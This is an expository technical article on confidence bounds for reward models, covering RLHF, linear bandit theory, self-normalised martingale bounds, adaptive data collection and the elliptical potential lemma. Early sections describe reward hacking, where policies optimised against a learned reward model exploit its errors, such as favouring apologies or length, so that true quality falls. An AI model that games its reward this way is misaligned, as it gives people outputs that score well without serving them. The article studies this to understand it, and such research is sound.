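# Confidence bounds for reward models: from linear and neural bandits to preference learning

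## What a confidence bound on a reward model says

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to an AI system's output for a given prompt. Developers fit it to human judgements and then use its scores during training, when the system produces too many outputs for people to grade. Because the judgements are limited in number and partly random, the scores contain errors. A confidence bound limits the distance between the score and the true reward, and the limit holds with a stated probability, written 1 − δ. In this theory, the true reward is the function that the judges' answers would reveal if they could be asked without end, which need not match what is good for anyone.

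Most of the mathematics comes from the study of bandit problems, in which a learner must choose between options while still finding out how good they are. Researchers later applied it to reward models.

### Training a reward model and optimising against it

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preference data, which are records of which of two or more outputs a judge preferred, and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly on the reward model.

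Inferring scores from choices requires an assumption about how judges choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers output 1, with reward r₁, to output 2, with reward r₂, with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being preferred. An advantage of 1 gives the better output a 73% chance, and an advantage of 2 gives it 88%. The reward model is trained to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, and a bound derived from them limits the error in the difference between two scores.

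The scoring function is normally a language model too, with a small linear layer on top. That layer turns the model's final hidden state (the list of numbers that represents the prompt and response) into a single score.

Developers then treat the score as a target. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy, the system that produces the outputs, towards responses that score well. Another method, which takes less computation, is to draw many responses and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods search for high scores, but an output can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A statistical review with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), concludes that a reward model can be accurate on average over the recorded comparisons and still lead the policy to outputs where its error is large and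 positive. Those outputs also tend to be ones the judges rarely saw. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats reward hacking (scoring highly without giving people what they want) as a shift into regions where preference labels are scarce.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised against a learned reward model and measured the results with a stronger "gold-standard" one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises their finding that optimising harder for the learned score can eventually make the gold-standard score fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the two scores grows along predictable curves as optimisation gets stronger, and that retraining on fresh human feedback slows this growth but helps less each time. For users of reward models, the average error therefore matters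 less than the error on the outputs the policy will learn to produce, and a useful bound has to vary from one output to another.

### Bandits, features and widths

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions and observes only the reward of the action it chose. Regret is the total reward lost by not choosing the best action each time. In a contextual bandit, the learner also receives some information, called the context, before each choice. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats RLHF as a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the response as the action.

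If every possible response had a separate unknown reward, no dataset would be large enough to learn them all. The theory therefore describes each prompt and response together by a feature vector x, a list of d numbers, and assumes that the true reward is linear in x, r(x) = ⟨x, θ*⟩, where θ* is an unknown vector of d weights. Data about one response then gives information about every response with similar features. The assumption that the true reward lies in the class of functions being fitted is called realizability.

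Suppose first that the judges give numerical grades, each equal to the true reward plus noise. Ridge regression estimates θ* by the weight vector that minimises the sum of squared prediction errors plus a penalty of λ times the vector's squared length. The solution is θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ xₛyₛ, where yₛ is the grade given to xₛ and V = λI + Σ xₛxₛᵀ is the design matrix. V measures how heavily the data cover each direction in feature space, and does not depend on the grades.

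A confidence set is a set of weight vectors that contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ. For ridge regression it is an ellipsoid around θ̂, longer in directions that the data cover poorly, and its size is set by the radius β. If the set contains θ*, the predicted reward at any x is off by at most the confidence width, β√(xᵀV⁻¹x). If n observations all have the same feature vector, of length 1, then the square root at that vector is 1/√(λ + n), so four times the data roughly halves it. At any perpendicular vector of length 1, it stays at 1/√λ however large n becomes.

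The width gives each predicted reward an upper and a lower limit. Choosing by the upper limit (optimism) makes a learner explore outputs it knows little about, while choosing by the lower limit (pessimism) keeps it away from them. Zhu and colleagues proved that the ordinary estimate from comparisons converges to the true weights when the error is measured in the directions that the data cover. But they also constructed problems in which a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expectation, no matter how many comparisons it has. Under the same coverage assumptions, the shortfall of a pessimistic choice shrinks like √(d/n).

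### Errors that the width does not measure

A confidence width measures uncertainty that comes from having too little data, not how much judges vary. If two responses are equally good under the Bradley–Terry model, the next judge's choice is a coin flip, even after a million comparisons. More comparisons only reduce the uncertainty about whether the odds are even. Label noise does enter the calculation, because noisier labels make β larger, but a narrow width does not guarantee that the next judge will agree with the score.

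Mistakes that judges make in the same direction are a worse problem, because more data tightens the bound around the wrong quantity. If judges reliably prefer longer answers whether or not they are better, length is part of the "true reward" as the theory defines it, and the interval narrows around a function that rewards length. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward as a mixture of real acceptability and a spurious feature that the preference data happen to favour. In a small example from the paper, training on such a reward lowers the true acceptance rate, although the reward looked predictive on the training data.

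The boundary is not always easy to find in practice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A valid width would have been large for such responses, giving a warning, if they were rare in the comparisons, but small if they were common and judges liked them. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the same distinction, separating label error due to the limits of human judgement from generalisation error in the reward model. Confidence bounds deal with generalisation error, and only under realizability. If no linear function of the features matches the true reward, the width does not account for the mismatch.

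### Pointwise, uniform and anytime bounds

Even within that territory, the phrase "the error is at most w(x) with probability 95%" can express claims of very different strength.

- A pointwise bound concerns one input fixed in advance. For each x separately, the error at x exceeds w(x) with probability at most δ.
- A uniform bound covers all inputs together. With probability at least 1 − δ, there is no x anywhere at which the error exceeds w(x).
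- An anytime bound covers all inputs and all moments. With probability at least 1 − δ, no x and no time t exist at which the error exceeds the width computed at time t, even if the learner picks each new observation in the light of the earlier ones.

*Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2026) sets out how much wider a confidence bound must be to hold for every input at once rather than for one fixed input. The difference is easiest to see with Gaussian noise of variance 1, no ridge penalty, and inputs chosen without looking at the labels. At one fixed x, the error is Gaussian with standard deviation √(xᵀV⁻¹x), so multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% bound. To cover every x at once, the multiplier must be about √d, the typical length of a d-dimensional Gaussian vector. With 100 features and 95% confidence, it is roughly 11. The multiplier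 can be smaller for a finite list of inputs. For 1,000 outputs, dividing δ equally among them gives about 4.6.

These numbers matter because the pointwise bound requires an input chosen without looking at the estimate, and optimisation breaks that condition. If someone scores 1,000 responses and keeps the best, the factor of 1.96 no longer applies to the chosen response. The factor of 4.6 still applies, provided that the responses did not depend on the labels. A policy trained against the reward model does not choose from a fixed list, so it needs a bound that covers everything it might produce. Even then, the full factor of √d can be too cautious. Chandak and colleagues show that if existing data already give precise estimates in all but k of the d directions, the error is essentially k-dimensional.

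Adaptive data collection causes a separate difficulty, illustrated by an example from the same paper. There are d unknown weights, all in fact zero, so every observed reward is pure noise. The learner measures each of the first d − 1 features once on its own. Its last observation combines all d features, and it can choose a plus or minus sign for each of the earlier ones. The estimate of the last weight is then the last reward minus the signed sum of the earlier rewards. If the signs are random, the noise terms largely cancel and the error has standard deviation √d, as the formula predicts. But if the learner gives each earlier feature the sign opposite to that of its observed reward, the earlier noise terms all push the error in the same direction. With d = 100, the formula still gives a standard deviation of 10, while the actual error averages about 79. The design matrix has the same distribution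 in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

The uniform multiplier of 11 would have held in this example, since it allows an error of about 110 in that direction. But in general it isn't guaranteed to hold under adaptive choice either. *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (2026), a paper on the standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits, explains that the known adaptive bound adds a logarithmic term, which raises the radius from the order of √d to about √(d log t) after t observations. It cites a 2023 result by Lattimore that no bound can avoid this increase when an adversary picks the inputs adaptively.

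An anytime bound must hold at all times at once, and specialists have sometimes claimed this property wrongly. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (Wu, 2026) examines a widely used bound for estimators that give old observations less weight than new ones. The bound had been claimed to hold at all times with a radius that stays bounded forever. Wu's counterexample has a single feature that always equals 1, a true weight of zero and independent Gaussian noise, so adaptivity plays no part. Because the estimator keeps discounting old observations, recent noise never averages out, and a run of it eventually pushes the error past any fixed limit. The bound fails with probability at most δ at any single time, but over an endless run it fails at some point with probability one. Wu lists seven later papers that relied on the false version. The effect on most of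 them is probably modest, since for a known number of rounds T one can apply the bound at level δ/T, which adds only 2 log T under the square root, but each proof needs checking.

### Which bound applies

Three facts about a reward model decide which theorems are available for it.

The bound depends partly on the kind of label. Numerical grades can be fit by ridge regression. A comparison gives only one bit about the difference between two rewards, so the difference between the two feature vectors replaces x in the design matrix, and maximum likelihood replaces least squares. The slope of the logistic function then enters the bound, because a choice on which judges nearly always agree carries little information about the size of the difference.

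The choice of bound also depends on how the data were collected. If a developer collected one batch of comparisons on outputs chosen without reference to any labels, the simpler fixed-data bounds hold, and the remaining question is whether the batch covers the new policy's outputs. Many projects instead train a policy on the first batch, collect judgements on that policy's outputs, and train again. The later inputs then depend on the earlier labels, so only a bound that allows for adaptive choice is safe. A team that keeps collecting labels until the scores look right also needs an anytime bound, because its stopping time depends on the labels.

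The last is whether the features stay fixed. If the language model is frozen and only a linear layer on top is trained, the linear theory applies unchanged, and d is the length of the hidden state. Developers commonly train the whole network instead. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that reward training can also change the features in InstructGPT, the OpenAI model they use as their example, and that they hold the features fixed to keep the analysis simple. Once the features change, V depends on the labels, and d no longer describes how flexible the fitted function is. An ordinary language-model reward model, with all its layers trained on several rounds of comparisons, is therefore the harder case in all three respects.

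## Building a confidence set for a linear reward

Most later confidence bounds for linear rewards build on the one in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011). It handles one of the three difficulties of a real reward model, data collection that depends on earlier labels. It avoids the other two by assuming that the labels are numerical grades and the features stay fixed. In round t the learner picks a feature vector xₜ and receives the grade yₜ = ⟨xₜ, θ*⟩ + ηₜ, where ηₜ is noise. The learner may use all earlier inputs and grades to pick xₜ, but must pick it before seeing the noise.

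The user has to supply two numbers, S and R. S is an upper limit on the length of θ*, and R describes the size of the noise. The noise must be conditionally R-sub-Gaussian, which means that, given the past and the chosen xₜ, the expected value of exp(cηₜ) is at most exp(c²R²/2) for every number c. Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation R meets this condition. So does any mean-zero noise that stays within an interval of length 2R, so for grades between 0 and 1, R = 0.5 is always large enough. The noise need not have the same distribution in every round.

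### Why ordinary regression intervals fail

Textbook regression intervals treat the inputs as fixed. The earlier example showed how badly they can fail when a learner chooses signs to line up past noise, but they can also fail when the learner isn't deliberately exploiting the noise. Suppose a learner is comparing two equally good styles of response, and mostly samples whichever has the higher average so far. If the first few grades for one style happen to be low, the learner largely stops sampling it, and its average stays low. If they are high, the learner keeps sampling that style, and its average moves back towards the true value. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, and the amount of data each style gets depends on the noise in its grades.

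*Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) simulates this situation. Both actions had a mean reward of 0.3 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and the learner followed the ε-greedy rule, which usually takes the current leader but explores at random 10% of the time. Over 5,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each, the error divided by its textbook standard error was far from Gaussian, and the distribution across runs of the share of rounds given to an action had two separate peaks. Textbook intervals remain valid in large samples if the design matrix settles down to a non-random sequence, a condition Lai and Wei published in 1982, but the matrix doesn't settle when the two actions are tied.

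Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that Auer (2000), Walsh and colleagues (2009), and Li and colleagues (2010) had overlooked the dependence. The 2010 paper is the usual citation for LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm.

### Separating the noise from the estimate

The construction starts from the ridge estimate θ̂ₜ = Vₜ⁻¹ Σ xₛyₛ. Substituting the linear model for yₛ gives

θ̂ₜ − θ* = Vₜ⁻¹(Zₜ − λθ*), where Zₜ = Σ ηₛxₛ.

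Zₜ is the accumulated noise, and −λθ* is the pull towards zero that the ridge penalty exerts. Measuring the error in the norm given by Vₜ and applying the triangle inequality separates the two:

√((θ̂ₜ − θ*)ᵀVₜ(θ̂ₜ − θ*)) ≤ √(ZₜᵀVₜ⁻¹Zₜ) + √λ·S.

The last term follows because Vₜ is at least λI in every direction, so λ²θ*ᵀVₜ⁻¹θ* is at most λ‖θ*‖².

Only the noise term is random in a way that needs work. Zₜ is a martingale, which means that its expected next value is its present value, because ηₜ has mean zero whatever xₜ the learner picked. The quantity ZₜᵀVₜ⁻¹Zₜ is "self-normalised": the same inputs that build up the noise also build up the matrix that scales it. Theorem 1 of the 2011 paper bounds it. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all t at once,

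ZₜᵀVₜ⁻¹Zₜ ≤ R² [2 log(1/δ) + log(det Vₜ / λᵈ)].

The determinant of Vₜ is the product of its eigenvalues, so the second logarithm adds up, over d perpendicular directions, the log of the factor by which the data have increased coverage in each direction.

### Proving the self-normalised bound

Fix any vector u and define

Mₜ(u) = exp(⟨u, Zₜ⟩/R − ½ Σ ⟨u, xₛ⟩²).

This is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets in every round that the noise will push along u. Round t multiplies the wealth by exp(ηₜ⟨u, xₜ⟩/R − ½⟨u, xₜ⟩²). The learner picks xₜ before the noise arrives, so ⟨u, xₜ⟩ is already known, and the sub-Gaussian condition with c = ⟨u, xₜ⟩/R bounds the expected value of exp(ηₜ⟨u, xₜ⟩/R) by exp(½⟨u, xₜ⟩²). The remaining factor, exp(−½⟨u, xₜ⟩²), cancels this bound. The gambler's expected wealth therefore never rises, and a non-negative process with this property is called a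 non-negative supermartingale.

If the gambler could choose u afterwards, the best choice would point along the noise that actually occurred, and the resulting wealth would measure the size of Zₜ. That choice depends on the noise, so the argument above would not cover it. The way round this is to spread the initial stake over all vectors u in advance, with weights from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance I/λ. An average of supermartingales with fixed weights is again a supermartingale, and this one also starts at 1. The Gaussian density contributes −½λ‖u‖² to the exponent, which turns Σ xₛxₛᵀ into Vₜ. Completing the square in u and integrating gives

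Mₜ = √(λᵈ / det Vₜ) · exp(ZₜᵀVₜ⁻¹Zₜ / (2R²)).

The final step applies Ville's inequality, by which a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. Taking logarithms of Mₜ < 1/δ and rearranging yields the theorem. An earlier report by the same authors, *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), proves the same result by stopping the process at the first round in which the bound fails. The expected wealth at that round is still at most 1, so Markov's inequality limits the probability of ever stopping to δ. Neither proof requires splitting δ across rounds.

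Each assumption has its own place in this argument, which makes it possible to see what breaks when one fails:

- Linearity enters in the formula for θ̂ₜ − θ*, where any misfit would add a term that is not noise.
- The order of events enters when ⟨u, xₜ⟩ counts as known. A team that deletes grades because they look wrong violates this, since the inputs left in the dataset then depend on their own noise.
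- The sub-Gaussian condition keeps the expected wealth from rising. Graders who become stricter over time violate it, because their noise no longer has mean zero.
- The limit S plays no part in the noise bound and only covers the pull of the ridge penalty.
- λ has to be a fixed number, because it sets the weights of the average. Someone who tries K values and keeps the one with the best-looking result can repair this by using δ/K for each.

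The last point also explains the error in a bound for discounted data that Wu refuted with a counterexample. Wu traces the error to the averaging step. When old observations lose weight over time, each end time requires a different Gaussian, so the averages at different times do not belong to one supermartingale and Ville's inequality does not apply. For an endless run, Wu instead divides δ unevenly across rounds, assigning δ/(2t(1 + log t)²) to round t. The radius then grows like R√(2 log t), and Wu proves that no valid non-decreasing radius can grow more slowly.

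### The ellipsoid and the width at an input

Adding the two terms gives the radius

βₜ = R√(2 log(1/δ) + log(det Vₜ / λᵈ)) + √λ·S.

Theorem 2 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, θ* lies in the ellipsoid of radius βₜ around θ̂ₜ in every round. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the error |⟨x, θ̂ₜ − θ*⟩| at an input x by the width βₜ√(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x). The ellipsoid guarantee doesn't depend on x, so the bound is uniform over inputs as well as anytime.

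A user can compute βₜ from the data or, for planning, replace the determinant with its largest possible value. If no feature vector is longer than L, the eigenvalues of Vₜ sum to at most dλ + tL², and their product is largest when they are equal. The log-determinant term is then at most d log(1 + tL²/(dλ)), so the radius grows roughly like R√(d log t). The paper's simplified version has d log(1/δ) where this one has 2 log(1/δ). The paper's version is looser with three or more features and does not follow from the theorem with a single feature, so using the determinant is safer.

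Suppose there are two features, with λ = 1, R = 0.5, S = 1 and δ = 0.05, and graders have scored 100 responses with features (1, 0) and one with features (0, 1). Then V = diag(101, 2) and det V = 202. The two logarithmic terms are 2 log 20 ≈ 5.99 and log 202 ≈ 5.31, so the noise part of the radius is 0.5 × √11.30 ≈ 1.68. Adding √λ·S = 1 gives a radius of 2.68. The width is 2.68/√101 ≈ 0.27 along the first feature and 2.68/√2 ≈ 1.90 along the second, which is too wide to be useful for grades between 0 and 1. A response with features (0.6, 0.8) has a width of 1.52, almost all of it from the second feature.

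### What each setting does

Changing one setting at a time in the same example, with the same 101 grades, gives the following.

| Setting | Radius | Width, first feature | Width, second feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 2.68 | 0.27 | 1.90 |
| λ = 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.23 | 2.31 |
| λ = 10 | 4.62 | 0.44 | 1.39 |
| S = 3 | 4.68 | 0.47 | 3.31 |
| R = 1 | 4.36 | 0.43 | 3.08 |
| δ = 0.0001 | 3.44 | 0.34 | 2.43 |

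The set is valid for any fixed λ > 0, so the choice of λ matters only for the set's size. A larger λ narrows the set in directions with little data but widens it in directions with plenty. In a direction with no data, the width is βₜ/√λ, which is at least S.

S and R are different because setting either too low removes the guarantee. If the true weights have length 3 and the user enters S = 1, the radius is too small by up to 2√λ, and the ellipsoid may miss θ* even when the noise term stays within its bound. Each unit of excess in S adds √λ to the radius. If R is below the true noise level, the gambler's expected wealth can grow, and the actual failure probability can exceed δ by an unknown amount. If R is twice the true level, the noise part of the radius doubles. Bounded grades give a safe value for R, but there is no comparable value for S. Because S is an assumption about the unknown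 reward, the user has to justify it from outside the data or choose it generously.

Caution about δ is cheap. Going from 0.05 to 0.0001 makes a failure 500 times less likely and increases the radius by 28%.

### How it compares with earlier radii

Dani, Hayes and Kakade published a valid radius for adaptive data in 2008. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues restate it as R times the larger of √(128 d log t · log(t²/δ)) and (8/3) log(t²/δ), once t is large enough. It grows like √d · log t, while the 2011 radius grows like √(d log t). In practice, the constants matter more than this difference in growth. With d = 2, t = 10,000, δ = 0.0001, λ = 1 and feature vectors of length at most 1, the 2008 formula multiplies R by about 255. A 2010 bound by Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, extended to all rounds, multiplies it by about 214, and the planning version of the 2011 radius multiplies it by about 6.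 The last two also add √λ·S. Part of the reduction comes from not dividing δ among the rounds, and part from using the observed determinant instead of worst-case quantities.

The 2011 paper tested the effect on a two-dimensional problem in which both the actions and the unknown weights came from the unit ball. The noise was Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, δ was 0.0001, and each of the 10 repetitions ran for 10,000 rounds. The paper's algorithm, OFUL, follows the same optimistic rule as that of Dani and colleagues but uses the smaller set, and the paper describes the improvement in regret as an order of magnitude. A variant that recomputes its optimistic estimate only when det Vₜ has grown by a constant factor had similar regret with about 350 times less computation. The experiment covers a single easy problem and measures only regret, not how often the sets contained θ*.

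Regret is a poor test of that. *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* replaces the valid radius with an arbitrary positive constant α. If the set of available actions has a smoothly curved boundary, like a ball or an ellipsoid, regret per round still goes to zero, because small changes in the estimate move the chosen action and so make the learner explore every direction. In experiments on the unit ball, regret followed the predicted √t growth even though the ellipsoids excluded the true weights in most rounds, so low regret on a curved set is little evidence that the intervals are valid. Sets with corners don't force this exploration, and on a two-dimensional polygon, regret grows in proportion to time with constant probability for any small enough α. A finite list of candidate responses also has corners, so someone choosing among them can't count on curvature to make up for a radius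 that is too small.

### Sharper sets since 2011

*Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2023) shrinks the set by adapting the averaging distribution as data arrive. The method averages martingales over possible predictions of the rewards, and it can use past data to set the distribution for the next prediction just before that reward arrives. The distribution over earlier predictions must stay unchanged, which keeps the average a single martingale. A similar-looking step ruined the discounted bound because it lacked this consistency condition.

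The resulting constraint requires the vector of true rewards at the observed inputs to lie within a certain distance of the vector of observed grades, and this distance is small if the running predictions were good. The confidence set consists of all weight vectors that meet this constraint and have length at most S. Flynn and colleagues prove that their upper and lower limits are tighter than those of OFUL. The gain is greatest when R overestimates the noise, since accurate predictions show that the noise is smaller than assumed. Computing the tightest limit at an input requires solving a convex optimisation problem, while a looser closed-form formula takes less computation. The worst-case regret guarantee has the same order as before, so only the constants improve, but the tighter limits led to better results on several hyperparameter-tuning tasks.

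Other work relaxes the assumptions. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (Flynn and Reeb, 2024) constructs anytime bounds for kernel regression, which is ridge regression with a feature vector that may be infinitely long. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) derives ellipsoids for noise that is not sub-Gaussian.

*Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a connection with forecasting to answer whether one can remove λ, and with it the need to guess S. In online regression, a forecaster predicts each yₜ after seeing xₜ, and regret is the forecaster's total squared error minus that of the best linear rule in hindsight. If the outcomes are fair coin flips between −1 and 1, no forecaster can do better on average than always predicting 0, and the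 regret of that forecast equals the self-normalised noise computed without λ. Rakhlin and Sridharan had earlier shown a converse, that a bound on the noise for the worst possible martingale implies a forecaster whose regret is equally small up to a constant factor. An impossibility proof for either regret or noise therefore applies to the other.

With a single feature, Chen and colleagues prove that the expected self-normalised noise without λ grows only like log T over T rounds, whatever the inputs. With two or more features, no useful general bound exists, even for inputs of length at most 1, so the regulariser in the 2011 proof can't be dropped in general. Chen and colleagues can drop it if, given the past, the distribution of the next input has a bounded density relative to some fixed reference distribution. A learner that deterministically picks a single point from a continuum violates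 that condition.

### The unavoidable cost of adaptive data

If the inputs are fixed in advance, the noise part of the error at one given x exceeds R√(2 log(2/δ)) · √(xᵀV⁻¹x) with probability at most δ. The adaptive bound has an additional log-determinant term. In the two-feature example, this term makes little difference, raising the factor in front of √(xᵀV⁻¹x) from 1.36 to 1.68. With 100 features, 10,000 grades spread evenly over them, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, it raises the factor from 2.7R to 21.6R.

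*A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (Lattimore, 2023) constructs a case in which no estimator can avoid the extra term. With equal probability, either all weights are zero, or the first weight is 1 and the others are random. The learner cycles through the other d features, estimating their weights. In every round it also sets the first feature to the value that cancels the reward predicted from the others, so both hypotheses predict a grade of zero. The grades then carry no information about the first weight, and the best guess stays at ½ however long the run lasts. But the first feature varies throughout, so the design matrix grows in that direction and the textbook standard error shrinks. With d = 100, λ = 1 and a run of length 10,000, the best estimator's root-mean-square error is about 9.5 of these standard errors by Lattimore's formula, compared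 with about 1 for fixed inputs.

The result also rules out a much slower growth of the radius, like log log t, in more than one dimension. Two published bounds, one of them by Lattimore and Szepesvári (2017), had claimed such growth, and Lattimore finds errors in both proofs.

Lattimore's proof treats time as continuous. For ordinary rounds and a fixed number d of features, Khamaru and colleagues prove that some selection rule forces every estimator to have an expected squared error of order d log n, measured in squared standard errors, if n is at least of order d³. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) settled the case of infinitely many features for the worst kernel. With infinitely many features, the information gain, which is the largest possible log-determinant after n observations, can grow like a power of n. Their example combines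 one linear feature with a family of periodic functions, and the learner uses past noise to control the linear feature. At a point fixed before any data arrive, the error exceeds a constant multiple of the adaptive radius with probability at least 6/11. It remains open whether the most common kernels (Matérn and squared exponential) have the same problem on their own, and whether intervals not centred on the ridge estimate could do better for a fixed kernel of this type.

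All these examples use selection rules designed to mislead, and ordinary data collection may well not require such wide intervals. One way to get narrower ones is to correct the estimate. Khamaru and colleagues add a weighted sum of the prediction errors to the least-squares estimate, computing each weight before the corresponding reward is observed. This restores a Gaussian distribution in large samples, and the resulting intervals can be narrower than valid least-squares ones by a factor of √(log n). The guarantee holds only in the limit of many observations with d fixed, so it is of limited use when d is the length of a language model's hidden state.

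The other way is to restrict the adaptivity. Hu and Simchi-Levi point out that the kernel bandit algorithms known to achieve the best possible regret rates work in batches or by elimination, which controls the dependence between inputs and noise. A labelling team can do the same by choosing all of a round's inputs before seeing any of its labels, and computing the interval from that round's data alone. For one input fixed in advance, the multiplier in the 100-feature example returns to 2.7, but the team loses whatever the data from earlier rounds would have added to the design matrix. Lattimore notes that algorithms modified this way generally perform worse in practice than the plain optimistic ones.

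## Adding up the widths with the elliptical potential lemma

To bound a learner's loss over a whole run, we add up the confidence widths at the inputs it picks. The radius grows only like √(d log t), so the total depends mainly on the norms √(xₜᵀVₜ₋₁⁻¹xₜ), where Vₜ₋₁ is built from the data before round t. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the squares of these norms. Most bandit proofs use the version in a 2011 paper by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, who trace the idea back at least to work by Lai, Robbins and Wei around 1980.

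### The lemma and its proof

Write uₜ for the squared norm xₜᵀVₜ₋₁⁻¹xₜ, and start from V₀ = λI. If no feature vector is longer than L, then

Σ min(1, uₜ) ≤ 2 log(det Vₙ / λᵈ) ≤ 2d log(1 + nL²/(dλ)),

where the sum runs over rounds 1 to n.

The proof tracks the determinant of V. Let A be the symmetric square root of Vₜ₋₁ and let z = A⁻¹xₜ. Then Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ + xₜxₜᵀ = A(I + zzᵀ)A. The matrix I + zzᵀ stretches vectors along z by a factor of 1 + ‖z‖² and leaves perpendicular ones alone, so its determinant is 1 + ‖z‖², which equals 1 + uₜ. Each observation therefore multiplies the determinant by exactly 1 + uₜ, and taking logarithms over the whole run gives

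Σ log(1 + uₜ) = log(det Vₙ / λᵈ).

The first inequality follows because min(1, u) is at most 2 log(1 + u) for every u ≥ 0. The second uses the same worst-case determinant as the planning version of the radius.

With d = 10, n = 10,000 and L = λ = 1, the bound is 20 log 1001, or about 138. The squared norms then average at most about 0.0138, and the norms average at most about 0.12, before multiplying by the radius. A learner that cycles evenly through ten perpendicular axes has squared norms summing to about 75 and an average norm of 0.06. The bound can't be far off in general, because u is never less than log(1 + u), so the untruncated sum is always at least log(det Vₙ / λᵈ). The factor of 2 can also be reduced to 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44.

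The truncation at 1 matters only when λ < L², because the squared norm cannot exceed L²/λ. With L = 1 and λ = 0.001, for example, the first squared norm can be 1,000. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) proves a generalisation of the lemma that accounts for the starting matrix and allows it to be nearly zero.

### A shrinking ellipsoid

For a fixed radius, the volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to 1/√(det V). A large norm at xₜ means the ellipsoid is long in that direction, and observing xₜ shortens it. An observation with uₜ = 1 removes 29% of the volume, while one with uₜ = 0.01 removes only 0.5%. Since the determinant can't exceed (λ + nL²/d)ᵈ, the learner can make only a limited number of observations with uₜ as large as 1.

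*The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori, 2020) proves the lemma by following the d eigenvalues of V separately. The proof measures each squared norm just after its observation enters V. It bounds that squared norm by adding up, over all the eigenvalues, each eigenvalue's increase divided by its new value. Over a whole run, the terms for one eigenvalue add up to at most the logarithm of the factor by which it grows, so the bound contains d logarithms. The paper also cites a 2019 result by Li, Wang and Zhou that the sum of the unsquared norms can reach the order of √(n log n) even with one feature. To reach that order, the feature values have to start very small and grow geometrically. Repeating the same unit vector gives a sum of only about 2√n.

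A related result counts the rounds with large norms instead of summing them. Gales, Sethuraman and Jun (2022), in *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits*, show that, for L = 1, the squared norm exceeds 1 in at most

(2d / log 2) · log(1 + 1/(λ log 2))

rounds, however long the run. Their proof builds a second design matrix from those rounds alone. This matrix contains less data, so norms under its inverse are at least as large, and each of its H observations at least doubles its determinant. The determinant is therefore at least 2ᴴλᵈ, but it is also at most (λ + H/d)ᵈ. Taking logarithms gives H ≤ (d / log 2) log(1 + H/(dλ)), and since H outgrows any multiple of its own logarithm, this puts a ceiling on H that does not involve n.

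*Improved Regret Analysis for Variance-Adaptive Linear Bandits and Horizon-Free Linear Mixture MDPs* (Kim, Yang and Jun, 2021) extends the count to any threshold q on the squared norm by replacing log 2 with log(1 + q) in the argument above. For d = 10 and L = λ = 1, solving the inequality numerically shows that the norm exceeds 0.5 in at most 112 rounds and 0.1 in at most about 6,500, however long the run.

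### The regret of OFUL

In round t, OFUL considers every pair of an available action x and a weight vector θ in the confidence set, and picks the pair (xₜ, θ̃ₜ) with the highest predicted reward ⟨x, θ⟩. If the set contains θ*, one of these pairs is the best action with θ*, so the best action's true reward is at most ⟨xₜ, θ̃ₜ⟩. The loss in round t is therefore at most ⟨xₜ, θ̃ₜ − θ*⟩. Both weight vectors lie within βₜ₋₁ of the centre of the ellipsoid, so the loss is at most 2βₜ₋₁√uₜ, twice the width at xₜ.

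Optimism removes the width at the best action from this bound. This matters because the lemma covers only the widths of observed actions, and the learner may seldom or never observe the best one. A learner that simply picks the action with the highest estimate can lose as much as the width at its choice plus the width at the best action, and the second width need not shrink.

Suppose λ ≥ L², so that no squared norm exceeds 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts the bound on squares into a bound on the sum of losses rₜ:

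Σ rₜ ≤ √(n Σ rₜ²) ≤ 2βₙ√(n Σ uₜ) ≤ 2βₙ√(2nd log(1 + nL²/(dλ))).

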